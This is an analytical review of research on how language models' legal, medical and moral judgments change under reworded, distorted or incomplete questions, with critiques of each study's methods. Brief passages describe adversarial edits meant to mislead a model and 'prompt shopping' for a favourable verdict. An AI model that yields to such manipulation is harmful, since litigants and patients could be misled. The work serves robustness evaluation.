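Accuracy generally fell with every kind of distortion, although denser typos did not always lower it further. The ranking of the three models also changed. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer that is far from definitive, because the sample was small and all the models came from one company.

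That caution is justified, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% will usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 questions. On LEXam's open questions, which a panel of models graded out of 100, Fan and colleagues report scores of 43.7 for GPT-4.1-nano and 42.6 for GPT-4o-mini. A change in ranking between models this close in ability means little. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.6 and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 70.2, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how strong models handle typos.

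Lou and Shin regard scenic filler as a best case, since a sunset is easy to distinguish from a legal fact. A client's irrelevant details, such as Ben's trips to the hospital with Anna, look more like evidence. In other respects the distortions are more extreme than those in real messages, because few people mistype every second word and nobody describes a landscape between two answer options.

Random typos can also change a question's meaning. In Lou and Shin's example, an expert values a property "on demand of Katrina", which swapped letters turn into "no demand fo Katrina". Most readers would work out what the writer meant. A typo in "not" is more serious when a question asks which statements do not apply. Fan and colleagues found that models did worse on negatively phrased questions even without typos.

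The experiment's main limitation is that it barely tests the skill Lou and Shin consider missing from benchmarks. A law professor still chose the facts and legal issues, and the model still picks from four options.

### Tone, gender and format in medical cases

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave the same reworded cases to models and people, which few of the other experiments did. They started with questions from cancer patients, health questions from Reddit, and exam-style case descriptions. For the first two groups, a small model swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", or added exclamations such as "wow". For the exam-style cases, two copies of GPT-4 acted out a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers. Including the originals, there were 800 cases.

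Medical students and AI models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The 36 students gave 7,200 answers, three to each question about each case. The four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) gave 28,800, because each answered every question three times. On the messages from patients, the students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and nearly always advised more tests or referrals.

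#### Gender and style

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models' recommendations more than the students'. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they measured stability with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the reworded one. A model that answers "no" to every case is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is zero because its answers never vary.

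The measure also has a low ceiling for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If *p* is the share of "yes" answers, and stays the same after rewording, mutual information can't exceed

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A reader who says yes to half of the patients can score up to 0.69, while one who says yes to 1 in 50 can score only up to 0.10. The models almost always answered "no" on home care and "yes" on resources, so they would have scored low even if rewording had no effect on their answers.

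*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, led by Gourabathina, in which changes of tone, grammar and demographic detail shifted models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. Not every shift is an error, because a patient who writes "I think there was maybe some blood" has given a doctor less certain information than one who writes "there was blood".

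Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a larger effect. They put each of six descriptions of sex and race, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", in front of 150 MedQA questions and tested six models. The answer differed from the one given without a description in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The most consistent model, Google's MedGemma 27B, changed 16.0% of its answers. But the program that added the descriptions made the patient 45 years old whenever the question did not open with an age, even if the case was about a newborn, so some of the new questions contradicted themselves. Other changes may have occurred because models can give different answers when asked the same question again. The 20.3% therefore probably overestimates how often sex or race alone changes an answer.

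#### Conversations and summaries

Changing the format, by contrast, affected the students more than the models. When the students read a machine-written summary instead of the original case, they recommended home care over 30% more often and extra resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. The students also agreed less with one another about the summaries (kappa below 0.21, where 0 means chance agreement).

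The students weren't necessarily less reliable. The summary contains only what the simulated doctor asked about, so important findings may be missing. A student who sees fewer alarming findings is right to be less concerned, and a model that recommends the same tests regardless may not be using the findings. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest two possible causes, that information was lost and that models are better than people at interpreting text written by models.

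The comparison also puts the students at a disadvantage. No student saw two versions of the same case, because they might have recognized it, so each human comparison is between different people. Students often disagreed about identical text, which makes their recommendations look less stable in individual cases. That disagreement doesn't explain why the average recommendation moved so far toward home care.

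The dataset doesn't include correct answers, so it can't show whether the students or the models gave better advice. The students were also still in training, and all four models are now old.

### Leading questions and false premises

Ben's message ends by asking for the answer he wants. Yun and colleagues tested whether such questions influence a model by writing 6,614 pairs of patient questions, one positive and one negative, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Other pairs mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, or a doctor's opinion. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so the model did not have to rely on memory or search for evidence.

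Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model judged whether each answer described the treatment's effect on a medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. For comparison, the team asked the positive question twice.

| | Same question twice: answers agree | Positive and negative versions: answers agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
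| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations of four messages | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Two question types, technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 points |
| The same two types, plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

The framing accounts for only about four extra conflicts per hundred pairs. The models gave conflicting answers to 28% of pairs when the framing differed, but they also did so 23.8% of the time when the question was identical. Some of these conflicts are mild, since an answer of "higher" paired with "uncertain" also counts.

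The effect was larger in conversations (7.7 points) than in single questions (3.0 points). In the conversations, the patient first asked about the treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally thanked the model for a recommendation it might not have made. The conversation result is more relevant to practice because consultations often continue over several messages.

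Plain language made no significant difference. This is reassuring only for cases where the model is given the right documents. Often a system has to search for them, and a search for "womb cancer" may find different pages from one for "uterine carcinosarcoma". Yun and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to only 30% of questions from the public, and did better on questions from medical experts.

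#### Graded rewordings in the GAPS benchmark

A patient may also state something false as if it were settled. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, included this in a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer, based on a clinical guideline. Models write their own answers, and other models score them from 0 to 1 against a checklist of points that a good answer should contain and errors it must avoid. Each question has a clean version and three levels of rewording:

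| Level | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | A short, complete and unambiguous question |
| P1 | Synonyms and vague everyday phrases | "Kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function |
| P2 | Plausible but irrelevant details | Other illnesses, earlier medication or test results that don't affect the decision |
| P3 | A false premise or confusing logic | A claim that one diabetes drug can't be used because another is safer |

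Chen and colleagues report the effect of rewording for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On questions that required a treatment decision, it scored 0.62 in the clean version, 0.60 with irrelevant details and 0.33 with a false premise. False premises lowered the score most when they denied something the correct answer had to include. Vague phrases had a moderate effect, greatest on questions where the medical evidence was incomplete.

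There were only 17 treatment-decision questions and seven with incomplete evidence, so small differences between these scores mean little. The loss of nearly half the score after a false premise is much harder to attribute to chance. It is also a more serious failure than being distracted, because a patient who believes something false about a drug needs the doctor to correct that belief.

It is less clear that the vague phrases change only the wording. "Kidneys not great" doesn't convey how badly the kidneys are working, which a doctor may need to know before choosing a dose. If the original question was more precise, the best reply to the vague version might be to ask for the test result.

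False premises harmed answers far more in this benchmark than leading questions did in the experiment by Yun and colleagues. One possible reason is that the models in that experiment were given the trial evidence. The leading questions were also milder, since a friend's bad experience with a treatment is compatible with trials showing that it usually works.

### When decisive facts are missing

Lou and Shin knew of no legal benchmark that used anything but lawyer-prepared questions, but several now use simulated consultations. For *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues first gave three models the undergraduates' messages that lacked key facts. DeepSeek-R1 sorted the replies into four types:

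| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice and discusses how the missing facts affect it | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice without discussing them | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize how rarely the models pointed out that facts were missing. The second type of reply is also useful, though, and careful lawyers often answer that way. Counting both types, 32% to 41% of the replies dealt with the missing facts.

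In one of these messages, the writer had taken a neighbor's sheep after her flock ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbor took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he wanted to sue for their value. Kimi-K2.5 answered that he could. Its answer included no question about the document's terms, which might have given her the cornstalks.

These rates measure how often models answered without the missing facts, not how often they invented them. Lou and Shin quote a rate of 41.1% for models supplying missing facts without saying so, from *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025). That study concerns instructions to models in general, and the figure appears to describe how often models guessed a developer's unstated requirements, so it should not be used as a rate for law or medicine.

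#### How much a model recovers by asking

The main *LexPilot* test uses 432 real judgments from Chinese civil courts. A model wrote two consultations for each case, and legal experts corrected them so that one contained all the facts and the other left out the facts that decided the dispute. Ten models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims. In one condition, the models could first question a simulated client for up to three rounds.

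The scores below are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the court and penalize confusing "supported" with "dismissed" more than a smaller disagreement. The averages and the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Facts missing, no questions | Facts missing, questions allowed | All facts given | Share of the loss recovered by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
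| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |
| Average of all ten | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.510 | 25% |

Missing facts lowered the average score by nearly a third, and the models recovered only a quarter of the loss by asking questions. One reason is that they often asked about the wrong things. Even Claude Opus 5, when told to ask questions and given two attempts, asked no useful questions in 26% of the consultations. The models did worst when the dispute depended on an amount of money, where the relevant figures may be spread over several transactions.

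Claude Opus 5 did worse after questions about the wrong things than after no questions. It scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.557 in prepared dialogues where the client's answers supplied the decisive facts, and 0.386 in dialogues where the questions missed those facts. The extra exchange may make an incomplete story look complete. A system that always asks a few questions before giving advice will therefore seem more careful, but it won't necessarily be more accurate.

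#### Whether better models widen the gap

Lou and Shin warn that progress on legal benchmarks could increase inequality, because better legal reasoning mainly helps people whose lawyers can supply well-organized facts, while results for everyone else could stagnate or get worse. They cite *AbstentionBench* (2025) as a possible mechanism. In that study, training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer. Reasoning models did comparatively well on medical exam questions with the right option removed, so the same training may help in one situation and hurt in the other.

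The *LexPilot* scores support only one part of this argument, the prediction that better models widen the gap between clients who give all the facts and clients who don't. The three models that scored highest with all the facts also fell the most without them, by 0.195 to 0.235, while no other model fell by more than 0.171. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had the two highest scores when facts were missing, so better models helped the poorly prepared client too. The comparison covers just ten models.

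### Which design comes closest to deployment

The *LexPilot* test that lets the model ask questions, as a lawyer would, is the closest of these designs to a real consultation. It also has no answer options, and a court decided the outcome the model has to predict. But an AI model wrote the clients' messages, and the experts removed only the facts that mattered most. In the main test, the simulated client answers every relevant question from a complete list of facts. A real client may misremember, misunderstand the question or leave after the first reply. Predicting a judgment is only part of legal advice, since Ben also needs to know what to do next and whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

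The medical designs each capture a different part of a consultation. The Reddit posts in *MedPerturb* are the most natural text, because people wrote them about their own health, but there is no record of the right advice. The paired questions from Yun and colleagues simulate using a health chatbot that has already found the right studies, so they don't test the search. *GAPS* has the most informative scoring, because a free-text answer can lose credit for leaving out a warning or recommending something dangerous, but its results on rewording so far cover only one model and one disease.

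Lou and Shin make the strongest argument for testing real questions, but of these experiments, theirs least resembles a consultation. The indirect references in the March 2026 audit resemble one even less.

The scores are on different scales, so the problems can't be ranked exactly, but missing facts and false premises reduced performance much more than plain language or irrelevant details did, at least in the stronger models. A test that only changes the wording of a complete question will probably miss the larger risks of giving advice to the public.

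The undergraduates' 800 messages could be the basis for a better test because people wrote them, the courts' decisions are known, and experts have already marked the missing facts. Lawyers could score each AI reply on whether it asks for those facts and whether its advice would be safe to follow in the meantime. Researchers would still need live users to learn whether people answer the questions and what they do with the advice.

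## Legal interpretation and moral dilemmas under changed wording

A court had decided every dispute in the *LexPilot* test, so its developers could score predictions against actual outcomes. Many questions in law and ethics, however, have no agreed answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US insurance case involving the meaning of the word "landscaping". A contractor with insurance for his landscaping work installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. A few years later, the family successfully sues him over injuries their daughter suffered on it. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the insurance covers him, so a tester who marks one answer as correct is taking a side.

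Researchers who study such questions usually measure consistency instead of accuracy. They ask for the same judgment in several ways and count how often the verdict changes, which requires no answer key. This method can reveal that a model has made an error when its verdicts conflict, but it can't confirm that consistent verdicts are right.

### When wording should matter

"Is he covered?" and "Is he not covered?" depend on the same judgment, so a model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. But replacing "landscaping" with "gardening" in the policy changes the case, because the words of a contract are the evidence in a dispute about what it means.

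Moral stories are similarly sensitive to wording. "He forgot to call his mother" and "He didn't bother to call his mother" describe the same missed call but different attitudes. The speaker can also matter, because a reader may reasonably trust someone's account of their own quarrel less than a bystander's.

Some effects of wording are too large to defend in this way. Park, Leejinsil and Choi (2025) found that when a prompt contained words such as "must" or "ought to", models judged over 90% of everyday scenarios to be obligations, including scenarios that involved none. The word "must" alone can't create a duty, although people do use it to state duties.

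To interpret a changed verdict, we need to know how often the model's verdict changes when the same question is repeated word for word, and how people respond to the same rewording. Few of the experiments below measured both.

### Asking a model what a legal term means

US judges often interpret a term as ordinary English speakers would. They rely mainly on intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or large collections of text. In *Snell*, the federal judge Kevin Newsom also asked language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He reasoned that models trained on everything from novels to comment threads can predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case, about whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them, he described models more cautiously as a possible aid alongside dictionaries.

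In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested how stable models' answers to legal questions are when the wording changes. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions from earlier research, then compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers varied considerably with the wording, regardless of the model, training method or way of reading the output.

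With 10,000 paraphrases, the variation can't be due to a few odd sentences. But the paraphrases all come from five disputes, so they don't show how often typical legal questions get unstable answers. Claude also rewrote the scenario and the disputed term, sometimes substantially, so some of the conflicting answers may have been sensible answers to slightly different contracts.

*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025), a reply in the SMU Law Review Forum, accepts Choi's finding and proposes replacing the language model with a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Kieffaber and co-authors report that their classifier, Arbitrus, was perfectly consistent in a small version of Choi's test. They built Arbitrus, so they have an interest in the result. They also call the test "the defining test of judicial qualification", which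 overstates what it shows, because a program that always ruled for the insurer would get a perfect score.

#### Nine forms of the same question

Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They used 138 hypothetical insurance claims based on 46 real policies. An earlier study had already put these claims to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, with about 30 judgments per claim. The team left the facts and the policy unchanged and varied only the final question:

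- "Is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", and the same with "no or yes"
- Whether John is *not* covered
- Whether the model agrees, or disagrees, that John is covered
- Whether it agrees, or disagrees, that John is not covered
- A choice between "A. John is covered" and "B. John is not covered", in both orders

Fifteen models answered, which gives 2,070 pairs of a model and a claim. The model reached the same judgment under all nine forms in only nine of these pairs.

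The most confusing question forms caused much of this inconsistency. Four of the nine produced 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority. One of them asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that John is not covered, which many people would have to read twice. The survey participants answered only a plain question, so the survey doesn't show how often people would contradict themselves across the nine forms. Even without the four worst forms, the judgments were unanimous in only a third of cases.

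The models also differed greatly in consistency. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest of the instruction-trained models, split five to four across the nine forms on 129 of the 138 claims. A model that always said "yes" and always picked the first option would split five to four on every claim, so this model's answers probably didn't depend on the facts. GPT-4 was much steadier, giving the same judgment in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 claims and in seven for another 57. Overall, 82% of its answers matched its majority judgment on the claim.

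Purushothama and colleagues warn that a litigant could go "prompt shopping", trying different wordings until the model gives the answer they want. This would be easy with GPT-4, because at least one of the nine forms produced the opposite verdict for 133 of the 138 claims.

#### Agreement with ordinary speakers

The survey answers can be treated as approximately correct, since the legal question is how ordinary people understand the words. GPT-4 matched the survey best when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities predicted the majority view for 83% of the claims, using the best cutoff the team could choose from the survey results. Always predicting "covered" would have been right for 61%.

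Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one insurance claim, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of the people surveyed agreed, presumably because paint isn't water.

Purushothama and colleagues also discuss a study by Martínez with different data and a similar result. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning. These conclusions rest on different standards. A tool that is right 80% of the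 time may be better than a judge's unaided guess, but it is still a poor basis for deciding a single case, especially if one side chose the wording of the question.

Most of the 15 models were small and had little training beyond predicting text. The team chose such models because Newsom's argument is about what models learn from large amounts of text. Newer models may give steadier answers. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the question, but its judgments still did not match people's well enough to make it a good guide to ordinary meaning.

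Repeat disagreement, or how often a model contradicts itself on an identical question, is not always small in law either. Purushothama and colleagues cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked commercial reasoning models which party should win a case. The models sometimes named different winners in response to the same prompt.

### Changes that should alter a legal result

A lawyer needs a model to give the same answer when a question is only reworded, but a different answer when a decisive fact changes, such as Anna's signed letter in the hypothetical house sale.

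In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 8,000 short cases in Chinese criminal law to test whether a model changes its answer when the legal result changes and keeps it otherwise. The model had to list the statutes that applied. Some edits to the cases changed the legal result, for example by turning an intentional act into a negligent one or adding self-defense. Others should have made no difference, such as a fabricated legal authority, an emotional appeal or an instruction to reach a particular verdict.

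| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant change: answer changed | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Relevant change: statutes correct | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Irrelevant change: answer stayed the same | 0.06 | 0.26 |

LexGuard, the team's own system, uses GPT-5.2 to extract the facts and propose statutes, then uses formal logic to check whether each statute's conditions are met.

The first row, as the paper defines it, gives credit for any change of answer, right or wrong. A model that changed its answer after almost every edit would score well, and the third row suggests that GPT-5.2 did this. The second row is more informative because it scores the statutes themselves.

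The irrelevant edits in the third row were attacks designed to mislead the model, so the row doesn't estimate what happens when a client rephrases a question. The answer was also a list of statutes, so adding or dropping a single one counted as a change. Even LexGuard changed its answer after about three quarters of the attacks. It would also help little with "landscaping", because it depends on turning statutes into precise conditions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully capture deliberately ambiguous provisions.

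Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, compared how rewording a legal question and changing the law it asks about affected AI verdicts in the same cases. Five open models read the facts of 30 European Court of Human Rights cases and decided whether each involved a violation of the Convention's Article 8, which protects private and family life. The team then reworded the question or asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Rewording changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and switching articles changed 31.0% to 58.6%.

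The models responded more to the law than to the wording, which is reassuring. But each model was tested on only 30 cases, and rewording changed only about four to seven of its verdicts. There is also no ideal rate at which verdicts should change when the article is switched, because a government may have violated both articles or neither.

In another part of the study, models had to choose the holding, or legal ruling, for which a US court had cited an earlier case. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe", at most 21.7% of the answers changed. They take this as a sign that verdicts often don't depend on the authority a model names. But a careful lawyer might also keep the same answer if the rest of the excerpt still described the legal issue, because the name of a case usually matters less than the rule it stands for.

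#### Human judges are not a fixed standard

People, including professionals, also respond to things that should not matter. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. The models read the incriminating and exonerating evidence in one order or the other, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Prompts that emphasized legal expertise or careful thought did not reliably remove the effect.

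An earlier experiment gave the same cases to people, including Polish judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys. They gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while sympathy influenced professional judges in the same experiment. That difference favors the model, at least by formal legal standards. A model whose answers shift when a case is altered is therefore not necessarily worse than the person it would assist, and a fair test has to give both the same altered cases.

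### Yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), published in PNAS, compared models with people. Its preprint describes two studies, the first of which gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. In the second kind, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more strongly than people did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, this happened whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

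The second study, with 490 people, added a test of wording. A hospital might ask, "Should we continue the treatment?" or "Should we stop the treatment?" Answering "no" means stopping in the first case and continuing in the second. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so their decision could depend on how the question was worded. People showed no such tendency. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, which compares yes-or-no answers with ratings on a scale, also reports that models lean toward negative judgments.

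#### What the "no" consists of

Two contradictory answers from a model don't show whether its moral judgment changed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a particular word and a position, first or second, among the options. Huang separated these in 1.35 million trials with 20 established dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

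The method starts with two questions that differ only in whether "yes" means supporting a course of action or rejecting it. Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that support the action when support means "yes", and *p*₋ the share when support means "no". Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, and pull toward "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

If a model supports the action 30% of the time when that requires a "yes" and 70% of the time when it requires a "no", its stance is 0 and its pull is −0.4. The stance is 0 because its answers favor neither side of the dilemma overall, and the pull is negative because they lean toward "no".

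Reversing the order of the options separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the published breakdown implies a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the pull toward whichever option comes last.

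Finally, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Any remaining preference for affirming what the question proposes can't come from the words "yes" and "no". Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment.

| Model | Apparent pull toward "yes" | Due to the word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
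| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Luna's position figure is calculated from the other two. For the two Claude models, Huang's results support a mild reading of the PNAS finding. The models favored a particular word and position on the page, but showed no clear preference for the negative verdict itself. Luna, tested without reasoning, would pass an ordinary check with reversed questions, even though it had a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed, including with other sets of labels. More reasoning reduced Luna's verdict preference from 0.42 to 0.22.

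The word and position effects were largest on dilemmas where the model showed no strong preference. Where it clearly favored one side, both forms of the question produced the same decision.

Huang also let models state their decision in their own words, and had two other models classify it. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and never assigned opposite verdicts when both found a clear decision. The results correlated well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). A user who reads a full reply should therefore be less exposed to these effects than a program that reads only "yes" or "no". This evidence comes from 20 familiar dilemmas, so it doesn't show how models respond to new ones.

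#### Option labels and self-driving cars

An even smaller change can make a model appear to have different values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Royal Society, 2025), Oh and Demberg repeated an experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model must choose who dies, for example the passengers or two elderly men and a woman crossing on a red light. Across 50,000 scenarios, the choices seem to reveal whether the model prefers to save the young, the fit or the law-abiding.

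Oh and Demberg first reproduced the published preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and almost all of its preferences reversed. The model now nearly always picked B or failed to give a valid answer. Some of the invalid answers were refusals to choose because both cases involved deaths. Oh and Demberg consider such a refusal a good response in principle, but they had to exclude these answers from the analysis.

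A model that always picks option B can still appear to have moral preferences. If option B saves young people more often than option A, the model will seem to value youth. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original scenarios. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the traits.

### Who tells the story

Another experiment used real quarrels. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or said they needed more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited the posts in three ways:

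- **Surface edits** removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- **Changes of perspective** retold the conflict as a third-person story, or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's usual language.
- **Persuasion** added a sentence such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all preserved the main conflict. The models also judged every original post three times, which measures how often their judgments of the same text differ.

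| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Verdict changed by surface edits | Verdict changed by perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

#### Surface edits and repeat disagreement

The paper concludes that the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after surface edits is largely within the 4% to 13% that differed when the models were run three times on identical text. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because three runs give a model three chances to produce an unusual verdict, while each edited post gives it only one.

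To estimate the difference, suppose a model gives its usual verdict with probability *p* and one other verdict with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3*pq*. A single new run differs from the usual verdict with probability *q*, which is about a third of 3*pq* when *q* is small and two thirds when the model is evenly split. The 8.3% in the table therefore corresponds to about 3% to 5.5% for a single repeat, which is below 7.5%.

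By this estimate, surface edits had a small effect on every model except DeepSeek-V3. The effect was clearest in GPT-4.1, where chance would explain at most 2.6 of the 7.3 points. Such an effect is not necessarily a fault, because removing a sentence can remove a fact that someone considered important.

#### What changed with the perspective

Retelling a post from a different perspective changed 24.3% of verdicts, far more than disagreement between repeated runs can explain. Third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person ones changed 21.3%, even though the same person was still telling the story. Most of the effect may therefore come from rewriting the whole post and dropping the forum's language, with the switch to a third-person narrator adding about six points. A full paraphrase in the original voice would show how much comes from rewriting alone.

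The experiment had no human comparison for these retellings. A person who read a neutral account instead of a complaint might also decide that both sides share the blame, as the models tended to do. The results in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, 2026) are harder to justify. Across six families, models were more likely to judge a sentence "fair" when it was in the third person and less likely when it was in the second. Gender had the strongest effect, with models favoring non-binary subjects and disfavoring male ones.

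Verdicts that blamed both parties or neither changed most often, and those that blamed the other party changed least. Only this ranking is useful, because the published rates for the individual verdicts are too high to fit the overall average of 12.4%. The ranking is consistent with Huang's finding that wording matters most when a model does not strongly favour one answer. Verdicts that varied when the same question was repeated were also more likely to change when it was reworded. A user can check for this variation by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If the verdict varies, the model has no stable answer for the case.

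#### A defense that backfired

In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

Across the whole set, self-justification also increased verdicts against the narrator, by 1.9 points. This runs against the common worry that models side with whoever is talking. The harsher verdicts may even be reasonable, since refusing to consider the other side can be part of what went wrong. But the man treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, and he would have received a kinder answer if he had asked politely.

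#### How the question is set up

The instructions also affected the verdicts. In a smaller test, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Removing all instructions and letting the model reply freely changed 55.0%.

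The paper concludes that such choices outweigh everything else, but the comparison isn't fair because the smaller test contained a far larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily. It deliberately included equal numbers of each verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict.

The 55.0% figure should also be treated with caution, because another model sorted the free replies into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the replies, they agreed on only 66.1%. Of the free replies, 21.0% contained no verdict. This probably explains the contrast with Huang's free-text results, since Huang explicitly asked for a decision between two courses of action.

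When told to give a verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases, but they did so in only 9.2% when they replied freely to the post. In the free replies, they mostly offered support and practical suggestions. A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gets this kind of reply, so a model's verdicts on a benchmark can be a poor guide to what it tells users.

All four models are from 2024 or 2025. Four reasoning models took the same smaller test and changed 19.4% of their verdicts, so longer reasoning had not solved the problem in that generation.

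### Familiar dilemmas with new facts

In medical ethics, models may be too consistent. In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Soffer, Klang and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and found that models gave the familiar answer even though the facts had changed.

In a classic dilemma, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs, and nearly everyone says the surgeon must not. Now suppose the visitor has died in an accident and was a registered organ donor. A model that still objects to using his organs, on the ground that nobody may be used as a means to save others, has recognized the original dilemma but missed the changed facts. It would still score well on a paraphrase test because its answer never changes.

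Hospital ethics committees often deal with cases that resemble a textbook dilemma except for one fact, such as a signed consent form. Test questions about everyday quarrels and self-driving cars are a weak substitute for these. A better test would include each hospital case, a paraphrase of it, and a version with a decisive fact changed, and have clinicians and ethicists judge all three.

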